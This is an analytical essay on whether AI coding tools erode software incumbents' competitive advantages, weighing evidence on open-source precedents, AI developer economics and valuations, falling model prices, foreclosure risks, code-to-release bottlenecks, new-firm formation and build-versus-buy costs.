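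The argument that incumbents can use the same tools is weaker than the one about complementary assets. Baillie Gifford reports that Monday.com stopped its whole technology organisation for a month to make staff adopt AI, and that a system of AI agents then cut an eight-year effort to six months. A challenger with similar agents could do the same, and it has more catching up to do. Damodaran's point about competitors who buy the same tool also applies, since competition would pass the savings on to customers. Incumbents therefore need the tools to keep up, but the tools won't put them ahead unless they also have something challengers can't buy.

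### Whether AI has favoured large companies

Large companies gained the most from earlier forms of AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) used résumés and job advertisements to measure how many people with AI skills American companies employed in the 2010s. Companies that invested more in these workers grew faster in sales, employment and market value, mainly because they brought out more new products. The growth was strongest among companies that were already large, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated.

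At that time, using AI usually meant hiring scarce specialists and training a model on the company's own data, and large companies had an advantage in both. A startup can now rent a general-purpose model that already writes code, so the old pattern might not continue.

*AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) examined all new company registrations in China from 2021 to 2024 and found that generative AI mainly encouraged small firms to enter. The effect was largest in areas with many AI specialists, which suggests that expertise still mattered even when anyone could use the tools. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) found that generative AI led many people to start businesses alone, without a proportional increase in high-quality, growth-oriented ventures.

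Both results fit Teece's argument. If AI makes products cheaper to build but does little to help companies sell them or earn customers' trust, many people will launch products but few will build companies that become serious rivals. However, the Chinese registration data end in 2024, when AI models could do much less without human help than they can now.

### The precedent of free software

Companies could use and modify open-source business software for free long before generative AI. During the internet boom, many people expected open-source programs to kill off proprietary software. Morningstar's *What AI means for US software companies' moats* points out that dozens of proven open-source alternatives to major applications now exist, yet Salesforce and ServiceNow, which sells software for managing companies' internal services, grew rapidly. Customers were paying for design, support, documentation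 and help with problems as well as for code.

Buyers still chose to pay after the price of a usable copy had fallen to zero, which is good evidence that the cost of writing software was not the whole moat. But customers who used the free program had to adapt it, install updates and repair it when it broke, and AI agents may be able to do much of that work.

Suppose a customer pays $600,000 a year for a 1,000-seat software subscription. A free alternative would need four engineers at $200,000 each, or $800,000 a year, so the subscription costs less. If AI agents can do three-quarters of the engineers' work for $50,000 a year, the free program costs $250,000, and switching saves the customer $350,000. But if running its own system also adds a 5% yearly chance of a failure that costs $10 million, the expected loss is $500,000 a year. That brings the cost of the free program to $750,000, so the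 customer would save money by switching only if the agents were reliable enough to lower the risk of failure.

Open-source software has displaced paid products where users could maintain it themselves. Linux, a free operating system, replaced paid versions of Unix on most servers, which engineers maintain. Salesforce's typical users are salespeople, who usually can't maintain software. If AI agents give a sales department the equivalent of its own engineers, open-source alternatives may displace Salesforce as Linux displaced Unix. Even then, some of the profit could go to companies that offer support. Red Hat built a large business supporting Linux without owning it exclusively, and IBM bought Red Hat for $34 billion in 2019.

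Morningstar also argues that a global company can't replace all its software and procedures in a few years. That should slow any losses, but a wide rating is a 20-year forecast, and even a cautious customer has time to change supplier in 20 years. Morningstar evidently didn't find the open-source precedent reassuring enough to leave the ratings alone, since its review lowered the ratings of both companies it cites. Its podcast The Morning Filter discussed ServiceNow's downgrade alongside those of Salesforce and Adobe.

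## The case that profits move to AI developers and computing suppliers

A startup that uses AI to challenge Salesforce has to pay for an AI model, and so does Salesforce when it adds AI agents. Whichever wins the customer, part of what the customer pays goes to AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and to the companies that supply them with chips and data centres. On this view, software companies' excess returns move to these developers and suppliers instead of disappearing.

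Traditional software costs its seller almost nothing per additional user, but an AI feature uses computing power every time somebody runs it, so heavy users can cost far more than light ones. *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (Gupta, 2026) examined published prices for AI products and found that established sellers such as GitHub and Notion had added usage charges to their per-user fees. If customers won't pay those charges, the cost of the model comes out of the seller's margin.

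The developers have large bills too. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Our latest work* by Epoch AI, a research group. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, made a profit of $65.3 billion in the quarter to 25 October, or 56% of its $115.8 billion revenue, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

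### How competition among suppliers divides the profit

Suppose an application is worth $100 a month to a customer. Selling and supporting it costs $30, and running the AI model behind it costs the AI developer $20. Both figures include a normal return on capital, so the remaining $50 is excess return to divide.

If only one developer has a good enough model, it can charge the seller up to $70. At $70, the seller just covers its costs and the developer keeps the whole $50. If two developers have identical models, each would rather supply the seller at $60 than lose the business at $70, so they undercut each other until the price is close to $20.

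Now suppose the second developer's model is slightly worse, so an application built on it is worth only $85. A seller that buys this model for $20 has $35 left after its other costs. The better developer has to leave the seller at least that much, so it can charge no more than $35 for its own model. Its excess return is $15, which is how much more the application is worth with the better model.

| Models available | Most the best developer can charge | Its excess return | Left for the seller or its customers |
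|---|---|---|---|
| One | $70 | $50 | $0 |
| Two, one of them $15 worse | $35 | $15 | $35 |
| Two equally good | $20 | $0 | $50 |

AI developers keep the money that software companies lose only if they have a strong competitive advantage of their own. A seller whose application is easy to copy has to pass that money on to customers through lower prices.

The example gives the supplier all the bargaining power. In practice, even a sole developer might have to share the $50 with a seller whose customers won't leave, because the developer has no other way to reach them. Identical developers might also keep their prices up if none has spare computing power. The same arithmetic applies to chips. If several developers have comparable models but most need the same company's chips, the chip maker's position is closer to the first row than theirs, which is consistent with Nvidia's profits.

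### What OpenAI and Anthropic would have to earn

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic at $965 billion in May. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) calculates how much revenue the two companies would need in ten years to justify those valuations. Mauboussin and Callahan ran the same kind of reverse calculation for Microsoft, but solved for years of advantage instead of revenue.

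Let R be a year's revenue and m the share of it that becomes free cash flow. With a required return of r and growth of g after year ten, the valuation P has to satisfy

$$P = \sum_{t=1}^{10} \frac{R_t\, m_t}{(1+r)^t} + \frac{R_{10}\, m_{10}(1+g)}{(r-g)(1+r)^{10}}$$

The sum is the value of the first ten years' cash, and the last term is the terminal value. Peterson starts from annual revenue of $24 billion for OpenAI and $47 billion for Anthropic, based on their monthly sales at the time. Revenue grows at a constant rate, and m rises in a straight line from −10% (a loss) to its level in year ten. Growth after that is 2% a year. The remaining unknown is revenue in year ten.

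| Required return | Cash margin in year ten | OpenAI's revenue in year ten | Anthropic's revenue in year ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 25% | $1.32 trillion | $1.47 trillion |
| 15% | 40% | $797 billion | $879 billion |
| 10% | 25% | $571 billion | $638 billion |
| 10% | 40% | $347 billion | $386 billion |

Meeting the targets in the first row would require OpenAI to increase its sales by 49% a year for a decade and Anthropic by 41%. The targets in the last row would require 31% and 23%. Current sales hardly affect the targets, since doubling them for both companies lowers those in the first row by only 2–3%.

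About three quarters of the calculated value comes from cash after year ten. In the first row, OpenAI's free cash flow in year ten is $330 billion. If it then grew by 2% a year, the cash flow after year ten would be worth about $2.59 trillion at that date (330 × 1.02 / 0.13), or $640 billion today, which is 75% of $852 billion. Peterson finds that if competition halved this terminal value, both companies would need over 60% more revenue in year ten to make up for it. The companies expected to profit when others lose their moats therefore need durable moats as much as any software company does.

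The easier revenue targets look reachable. Peterson cites a Reuters report that Anthropic forecast revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028. Growth of about 9% a year from there would bring revenue to $386 billion by 2036. The profit margin may be harder to reach. Cloud marketplaces handled 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue and took about 16% of those sales in fees. Anthropic has also committed at least $518 billion to infrastructure over about a decade, and must pay roughly 80% of it regardless of how much its customers use. These large fixed costs would make a price war expensive for the company.

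The size of the market also limits how much AI developers can earn. If the world spends $5 trillion on AI software and services in 2036, OpenAI and Anthropic together would need 56% of it under the harder assumptions and 15% under the easier ones. Both companies are looking for income beyond selling access to models, such as advertising, stakes in service businesses and, potentially, royalties on drugs. Services alone won't be enough unless AI makes them far more profitable. The consulting firm Accenture generated $10.9 billion of free cash flow in its 2025 financial year, about 3% of what either developer would need in year ten under the harder assumptions.

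By October, investors were discussing valuations of about $1.43 trillion for OpenAI and $2 trillion for Anthropic. At those valuations, the combined requirement rises from $2.79 trillion to $5.37 trillion under the harder assumptions, and from $733 billion to $1.41 trillion under the easier ones.

### Falling prices and open models

An AI developer's product loses value unusually fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

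Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a new level of capability, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year, and slow to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competition and better technology bring the price down. This premium is the $15 lead in the example, which developers have to earn again with each new model.

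The prices customers actually pay have fallen more slowly. Developers charge by the token, a short piece of text. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that American businesses on the spending platform Ramp paid 68 cents per million tokens in September 2026, 41% less than in March. At that pace the price would fall about threefold in a year. The 13-fold figure holds performance constant, while Ramp's customers can switch to better models as they are released, and developers depend on them to do so. But the most advanced models' share of usage on Ramp fell from 53% in early August to 45% by September, as companies steered employees toward cheaper models.

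Ramp's figures also show that the developers are not interchangeable. Anthropic's average price was 90 cents per million tokens and OpenAI's was 48 cents. Some of the gap may come from the mix of models each company's customers choose, but a pure commodity would not sell at nearly twice a rival's price.

Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that rivals that give their models away are less of a threat than they seem, because the leading developers' own models are becoming much cheaper to run at any given level of performance. The example supports this as long as the better developer keeps its lead. If the cost of running both models falls from $20 to $2, that developer can charge only $17 instead of $35, but it still earns an excess return of $15 because its own costs have fallen as much as its price. A smaller lead would reduce that return.

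Proprietary models now have a short lead over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Many hosting companies can therefore sell the same open-weight model and compete on price. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores on a common index on 3 December. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, matched a score that a Claude model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

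A three-month lead matters only if customers will pay for the better model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that recent open models can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. Customers gain little from a better model if an older one already handles their task well. Developers can still charge a premium for work at the limit of what models can do, but they have to keep paying for research to stay there. Peterson points out that open models still need computing power and systems to serve customers, and that their makers might stop releasing them for free if they caught up.

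### How markets reacted to DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Two Chinese model releases gave investors a chance to reconsider who would profit from AI. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a Bank of Italy study, compares the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 with that of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Both were open-weight models close to the best of their time. The S&P 500 fell 1.5% around each release, but different companies took the largest losses.

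| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| MiniMax | no figure | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | no figure | −35.1% |

DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview, and reported very low training costs. Investors sold Nvidia shares because developers might need far fewer chips if they could build such good models so cheaply. Kimi K3 was much closer in price to its leading rivals. Running a standard set of tests on Kimi K3 cost 29% less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Kimi K3 was about half as fast. Taboga interprets Kimi K3's release as news of another capable supplier charging roughly the existing price.

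Other Chinese developers were the most exposed to such a supplier. Zhipu had offered the highest-scoring open-weight model until Kimi K3 came out, and MiniMax sold a similar kind of product, but neither had much else to sell. Alibaba and Tencent also develop open models, but they have cloud services, large customer bases and other complementary assets, so a better model from Moonshot threatened a smaller part of their business. In terms of the example, Zhipu and MiniMax lost their $15 and had no application seller's profit to offset the loss.

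The study can't establish that the releases caused these falls. Both periods overlapped with company earnings reports, and the second also coincided with a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. The study also has no January 2025 figures for Zhipu and MiniMax, which might have fallen sharply then too. Still, the fall in chip shares and the fighting don't easily explain why Zhipu lost 35% while Alibaba lost less than 1%.

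Investors' fears for Nvidia in January 2025 proved wrong. Its quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later, and has grown by another 40% since. People used AI models far more because they became cheaper. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers within days of releasing Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing power to serve them. More competition among developers can therefore benefit computing suppliers, at least until other companies make comparable chips.

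Usage data are less reassuring for the developers. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can easily switch between models, the share of tokens going to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64% in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026. Their volume still grew almost fortyfold because total volume grew even faster. However, OpenRouter probably attracts the customers most willing to switch. On Ramp, only 3.6% of businesses use open or Chinese models, according to Roytburg.

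### How a supplier could favour its own applications

An AI developer that can't earn much from selling access could try to take over its customers' business. Anthropic already competes with customers such as Cursor through its own coding tool, Claude Code. Economists call it vertical foreclosure when a supplier uses its control over an essential input to weaken rivals that depend on that input.

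*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models three ways a developer could disadvantage rival applications without raising prices. The developer could give them slower service, tighter limits or fewer features than its own applications get. Its AI assistant could send users to the developer's products when choosing tools for them. The developer could also reserve its most capable model for itself and selected partners. Worse service is most effective after rivals have built their products around the developer's model, so the developer might treat them generously at first and less well later.

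Foreclosure can lose a developer money, because its rivals are also its customers. Suppose a developer earns a monthly profit of $10 from access fees on each of a rival's 1,000 users, and would earn $40 on each user of its own application. If it slows the rival's service and 100 users switch to its application, it gains $30 on each, or $3,000 a month. If the rival responds by moving its other 900 users to another developer's model, the first developer loses $9,000 a month. Slowing the service therefore raises expected profit only if the chance of that response is below one in three.

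Besanson also concludes, more generally, that the incentive to discriminate grows with the profit on the developer's own application and shrinks as access becomes more expensive or rivals become more willing to leave. Price competition among developers can therefore strengthen or weaken this incentive. If the profit on access in the example drops from $10 to $2, the tactic gains $3,800 and risks only $1,800, so it is profitable even if the rival is certain to leave. But a rival with several good alternatives might switch before it lost any users, and then the developer would gain nothing.

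Besanson applied the model to the market of April 2026 and judged the conditions for foreclosure strongest at Google and OpenAI. Anthropic had little reason to give up access fees to help its consumer chatbot, because businesses and access fees supplied about 80% of its revenue. It had more reason to do so in coding, where Claude Code already had 54% of the market for AI programming tools. These assessments depend partly on Besanson's judgment about costs and customer behaviour. The model also probably exaggerates the danger of foreclosure, because it assumes a single developer and the real market has at least three.

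Anthropic had also limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to about a dozen partners working on cybersecurity. Such a restriction could give the partners an advantage over their competitors, but Besanson accepts that it can benefit the public if wider release would be dangerous.

As of April 2026, Besanson had found no public evidence that Anthropic favored Claude Code over rival tools built on its models. But nobody had systematically measured differences in treatment in public data, so any favoritism could have gone unnoticed. Besanson proposes comparing Claude Code with similar outside tools on speed, features and the amount of text they can handle at once.

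## Whether cheaper production has brought new products and new firms

All three views accept that AI has made software cheaper to write, but they disagree about the effects. If AI makes every advantage temporary, cheaper code should lead to new products that people use and new companies that take sales from established ones. If most strong advantages survive, programmers may write far more code, and even release more products, without taking much business from incumbents. AI developers are paid for the extra code in either case.

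The amount of code people write, the number of products they release, how much those products are used, and the sales that new firms take from incumbents need to be measured separately. Commentators often cite growth in one as proof of growth in the next.

### From more code to more releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how code becomes products. It covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code, and dates each developer's first use of an AI tool from public traces and records from Microsoft, GitHub's owner. The tools span three generations. Autocomplete, from 2022, suggests code as the developer types. Supervised agents, such as Claude Code, write and edit code while the developer watches. Autonomous agents, such as OpenAI's Codex, take on a task and return finished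 changes. Developers in the study who used agents adopted them between February and December 2025.

People often try a new tool when they are about to do a lot of work, so a simple before-and-after comparison would exaggerate its effect. Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who had been about as active over the previous 12 weeks and who submitted work at the same point one year earlier. Using developers from a year earlier reduced the risk that the comparison group was using AI without leaving a public trace. They compared how the two groups' output changed. The table shows the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the initial burst of experimenting was over.

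| | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,630% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% | 34% | 180% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 11% | 65% | 72% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 50% |
| Releases (numbered versions for users) | 10% | 20% | not measured | 30% |

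The last column adds up separate estimates, so no single group of developers showed the whole 180% increase in coding activity. The autocomplete users were a different group, from three years earlier.

To check whether busy periods could explain their results, Demirer and colleagues repeated the comparison for two tools without AI. Developers who bought a GitHub subscription showed no lasting increase in commits. Those who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, made 23% more commits, though Docker itself may have caused some of that increase. The 109% increase for supervised agents is much too large for busy periods to explain.

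The increase in releases is less certain. Releases rose 29% among Claude Code users, but Codex users released no more than the developers they were matched with. Demirer and colleagues also cite a randomised trial in which early-2025 agents slowed experienced developers by 19%. Random assignment is better than matching for establishing cause, but that trial used older models and tested experts on code they already knew well.

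A release can be a minor update, so 30% more releases does not mean 30% more products. But the study also leaves out people who used AI to write their first program, who are among those who matter most for competition. It includes only developers who were active before they adopted AI, and it counts releases only for those who had recently published one.

### Why most of the gain disappears before release

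Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. For example, a person has to check code before it goes into a product. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace the other. If it is above 1, plentiful code can largely make up for a shortage of reviewers. If it is zero, every piece of code needs a fixed amount of review, and any extra code waits in a queue. Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity at 0.25, which is close to the second case.

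Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by A while human effort at the next stage stays the same. The output of the next stage is then multiplied by

$$G = \left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, and θ measures how strongly a stage's output responds to a small increase in the output of the stage before. The estimates are σ = 0.25 and θ = 0.75, which make ρ equal to −3. If the supply of code becomes unlimited, the term containing A drops to zero and G is 0.25 to the power of −1/3, or 1.59, so the output of the next stage would rise by only 59%.

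There are five such steps between lines of code and releases. Autocomplete users wrote 3.3 times as much code, and applying the formula once for each step predicts 9.1% more releases, close to the 10% that Demirer and colleagues measured. Unlimited code would raise the prediction only to 9.4%, so once developers have about three times as much code, adding more has almost no effect on releases unless something else changes. With an elasticity of 1 and the same θ, 3.3 times as much code would have raised releases by 33%.

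The 0.25 is a rough figure. Demirer and colleagues fitted two numbers to five observations of autocomplete from 2022, and they call the result suggestive. The formula also assumes that developers don't spend the time they save on reviewing and testing.

When Demirer and colleagues applied this model to supervised agents, it explained only about a third of the agents' effect on files, commits and pull requests, because agents help with those stages as well as with writing code. Releases may therefore not stay scarce, despite the low elasticity. If human work is the constraint, a tool that takes over testing or review could raise releases much more than another improvement in writing code. Demirer told Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, that AI can relieve such bottlenecks where the work doesn't depend on technical or institutional knowledge.

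For now, the need to test and support software gives incumbents some protection. An established company already employs people who do this work, while an entrant has to find them. The entry cost in the free-entry condition has therefore fallen by much less than the cost of writing code.

The newest models in the developer study are Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released that December. Among the earliest Claude Code users, the increase in commits grew sharply after Opus 4.5 came out. If models have kept improving at the pace METR measured, today's can handle tasks about ten times as long as those two could.

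### More apps, but no more use of them

App store figures also include the newcomers whom the developer study leaves out. Between 2023 and early 2025, Apple's App Store received roughly 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month. By April 2026 it was receiving about 100,000. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in 2026. On Google Play, the store for Android phones, the number of new apps fell for a long time, reaching about 42,000 a month in January 2025, and has since recovered to about 60,000. The number of new projects did not increase on SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs.

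Demirer and colleagues measured use of new apps in the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores by adding up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals were roughly flat for Apple and Google Play between 2024 and 2025. Chrome's total fell, continuing a decline that began before coding agents arrived. On the App Store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. The share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

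Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps mostly don't reach users. Their figures are still consistent with an increase in the number of apps with a modest audience. If new apps doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 a month and the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings would still rise from 8,400 to 11,200. But total use of new apps hasn't grown, so there is no sign that they are drawing more people away from established ones.

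Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps are poor or whether people just don't find them. If the apps are poor, better AI models could soon make them competitive with incumbents' apps. If users have time to discover only a few new apps, a large number of good ones would mostly take attention from each other. Incumbents would then stay protected, because this crowding can cancel the effect of cheaper entry.

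These stores sell mainly to consumers, and the study doesn't cover software for large companies. A business may also take longer than three months to choose a supplier. The app figures are therefore weak evidence about Salesforce or Workday, though they show that a surge in new products can mean little by itself.

### Software that competes with commercial products

*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) follows public software creation until autumn 2026, so its figures include software made with much newer models. It first examines registries, where programmers publish packages of code for others to reuse. On PyPI, the registry for the Python language, the number of new packages a month grew by 26% a year before ChatGPT. Growth slowed to 1% a year between December 2022 and January 2025, then rose to 23% after coding agents arrived in February 2025. On crates.io, the registry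 for the Rust language, the rates for the same periods were 39%, 19% and 123%. Growth also picked up on the registries for Ruby and PHP.

The Python figures are less impressive than they look, because growth only returned to about its old rate. In March 2026, *So where are all the AI apps?* (Gallagher and Dimmendaal, 2026) found no general surge in Python packages, only spikes from spam and malware. An April update reported that new packages in March had exceeded 25,000, nearly double the figure for a year earlier. The paper also found that popular packages about AI received 21 to 26 updates a year, compared with about 10 for other popular packages. Some of the new activity therefore produces tools for working with AI, which don't compete with established products.

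Activity on GitHub has grown too. In the first quarter of 2026 developers uploaded changes 80% more often than a year earlier, whereas growth had previously averaged 15% a year. Uploads rose in 99% of the 184 economies in the data. New public projects rose by 67% over the previous 12-month period. In September 2026 a search found 16.5 million public commits that credited an AI tool, about 20 times as many as a year before. Many developers don't credit their tools, so these counts are better evidence that agents are widely used than of how much code they write.

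A count of new projects is weak evidence of competition unless some of them do the same job as a commercial product, so Malo and colleagues searched for projects whose creators described them as alternatives. The phrase "open source alternative" appeared in 3.3 of every 100,000 new GitHub projects in 2022 and in 11.9 over the latest 12 months. Among projects that at least ten people had bookmarked, which excludes most empty ones, the rate rose from 91 to 290 per 100,000.

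They also chose 12 commercial products in advance, including Photoshop, Notion and Grammarly, and looked for open-source projects that perform each product's main function. An automated screen accepted 575 projects, but only 45 met a stricter rule that the project must mention the product by name. Malo and colleagues treat 575 as an upper limit because they haven't independently checked all the matches.

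About a third of the 575 alternatives in the sample appeared after February 2025, so most existed before agents could write them. New alternatives were most prominent for simple tools. All six candidates for Screen Studio, which records a computer's screen, came after February 2025, as did four of the five for Smallpdf, which edits PDF files. This is roughly what one would expect if AI makes products cheaper to build but does little to provide support, trust or a network of users.

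Newer alternatives may also be more fragile. In the stricter sample, those from before ChatGPT have a median of 167 contributors, compared with four for the newer ones. Part of the gap arises because older projects have had longer to attract contributors, and projects may need fewer people now that AI can help. But a business that depends on a program with four contributors has reason to worry about whether anyone will still be maintaining it in three years.

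None of these counts can establish that AI caused the increase. Malo and colleagues have no comparison group that didn't use agents, and interest rates, hiring and the American tax treatment of software development changed over the same period. They still found that growth sped up when they moved the assumed starting date by a few months, but the best-fitting date differed between registries. The rapid growth in commits that credit AI makes some effect very likely, but its size is uncertain. A published alternative also may have no paying customers.

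### New firms in China

Existing companies can also launch new products, and new companies can use AI without selling software. The largest study of company formation, *AI as "Co-founder"*, covers 12.8 million Chinese firms registered from 2021 to 2024. Cai and colleagues divided the country into 166,156 areas of about five square kilometres. In 10,183 of them, someone had filed at least one AI patent between 2010 and 2019. Cai and colleagues expected people in these areas to make use of generative AI sooner, so they compared the areas with other parts of the same city before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

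The areas with AI patents gained about five more new firms a quarter than the others. Across all 10,183 areas, that is about 51,000 extra firms a quarter, or 6.0% of all new firms in China after the release. All of the gain came from small firms, with registered capital below 1 million yuan (about $140,000). The areas with AI patents gained 7.7 more new small firms a quarter than the others, but 3.1 fewer larger ones.

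Several checks support the result. The two kinds of area had followed similar trends before ChatGPT. Areas that were strong in other kinds of patents, relative to their AI patents, showed almost no gain. When Cai and colleagues left out Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, the gain was still four firms per area.

The size of the effect is much less certain. Limiting the influence of extreme values cut the gain from five firms per area to between 2.5 and 3.7, which would be 3.0% to 4.4% of new firms. A more serious problem is that the study measures the change in the number of firms instead of the percentage change. If small-firm registrations rose by half everywhere for reasons unrelated to AI, a quiet area that used to register four a quarter would gain two, while a business district that used to register 20 would gain ten. Areas with AI patents tend to be busy urban districts, so part of their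 larger gain could reflect the higher number of firms they already registered.

There were at least two such nationwide changes. China dropped its zero-Covid restrictions in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Retail showed the largest gain of any industry, and catering and entertainment also grew, as one would expect from either a reopening or AI. In July 2024, a revised company law began requiring shareholders of most new companies to pay in their registered capital within five years. That gave founders a reason to register less capital, which would cause some entrants to be counted as "small" instead of "large". The law came too late to explain the whole shift, which had begun by 2023.

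Cai and colleagues tested whether the result could be explained by places that already had many new firms. In areas that had more new firms before 2019 than their AI patents would predict, the effects were about 85% smaller. This suggests that AI expertise mattered, but many of those areas may still have had far fewer new firms than the districts with AI patents. The study is fairly good evidence that generative AI encouraged some people to start firms, but weak evidence for the figure of 51,000.

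Most of these entrants are unlikely to threaten a listed company. After retail, business services and the promotion of technology gained the most. More of the founders were starting their first company, and they had slightly fewer executives and shareholders. A new shop or marketing consultancy may take customers from a nearby competitor, but it doesn't compete with Oracle, whose customers would face switching costs if they left. It may also become a customer of an established software company.

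Founders who start companies with little capital may still be ambitious, however. Cai and colleagues found that experienced founders also started smaller companies than they had before, which fits the idea that AI lets them do the same work with less money. Registration data can't show whether those companies later won many customers. The data also end before coding agents were widely available, so they mostly reflect the use of chatbots.

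### New firms in the United States

More recent figures come from the United States, where people filed 501,609 applications to start businesses in October 2026, according to the US Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics Press Release*. October was the seventh month in a row with more than 500,000 applications, as Duprey (2026) notes in *Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month*. But the Census Bureau expects only 27,867 of the October applications, or 5.6%, to lead to a business with employees within a year.

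One-person firms account for much of the growth in business applications. Applications to start them have risen by more than 20% since early 2025, according to Nasdaq Economic Institute research reported in Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom* (2026). PYMNTS's *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs* (2026) cites an analysis by the trading firm Citadel Securities, which found that total applications had grown 24% since ChatGPT's release, and had grown fastest in the industries most exposed to AI.

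That pattern is consistent with AI making it easier to start a business. It could also mean that AI has made jobs scarcer in those industries and pushed people into working for themselves. An employee who becomes a freelance consultant counts as a new business but doesn't give any listed company a new competitor.

Studies of start-ups give more direct evidence about companies that could become serious rivals. Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2025), in *Prompted to Start*, found that start-up formation was 20% higher in industries more exposed to generative AI than in less exposed ones. A growing share of the start-ups sold new AI products rather than just using AI to run an ordinary business more cheaply. These companies could take sales from incumbents without copying any existing program, as Uber took business from taxis.

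*Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies existing American start-ups after ChatGPT's release. Those whose work was most exposed to AI cut staff within two quarters, mostly in junior roles and in jobs that involve carrying out other people's plans. They also became more productive, grew faster and moved more quickly between funding rounds. Because the study compares start-ups before and after ChatGPT, it captures the early effect of chatbots better than the effect of later agents.

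Venture capital firms responded with smaller and more frequent investments, and more new companies formed as a result. This would be expected if a first product has become cheap to build, because investors can then back more founders and give further money to those who find customers. It also makes the number of new firms a poor guide to the danger for incumbents. Business statistics count a company like Cursor, worth tens of billions of dollars, and a consultant working alone as one firm each. A handful of start-ups that grow as large as Cursor could take more sales from listed companies than all the businesses behind half a million new-business applications a month.

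## Whether buyers have switched to AI substitutes

New products and companies take business from an incumbent only if customers switch. A customer who wants to leave can choose a cheaper rival, build a replacement with AI agents, or give the task to a general assistant such as ChatGPT. Companies have mostly kept their business software, though many now build small tools that they would once have bought. Students with homework questions, programmers with coding questions and people who hire freelancers for small jobs seem to have switched much faster.

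### What it costs to build instead of buy

Malo and colleagues compare the two options for one customer and one task, because a customer rarely needs a whole product. A department that uses an image editor only to crop pictures and remove backgrounds can replace it with a tool that does those two things. Over a given period, building is cheaper if

$$B + V + M + U + \lambda F < P + I + A + S$$

On the left, B is the cost of writing the software, V the cost of checking it, M the cost of moving to it, and U the cost of running and maintaining it. λF is the expected cost of failure, which is the chance of a failure multiplied by the loss it would cause. On the right, P is the vendor's price, I the cost of connecting the product to other systems, A the cost of administering it, and S the cost of being locked in to the vendor. Malo and colleagues also allow for things that are hard to price, such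 as convenience and trust, which can favour either side.

Suppose a company pays $6,000 a month for a program, or $216,000 over 36 months, and the other costs of buying are small enough to ignore. The table shows what a version built in-house would cost over the same period, before and after AI cuts the cost of writing the code by 90%.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the code | $200,000 | $20,000 |
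| Checking it | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Moving to it | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Upkeep, at $3,000 a month | $108,000 | $108,000 |
| Expected cost of failure | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Total cost of building | $373,000 | $193,000 |
| Cost of the subscription | $216,000 | $216,000 |

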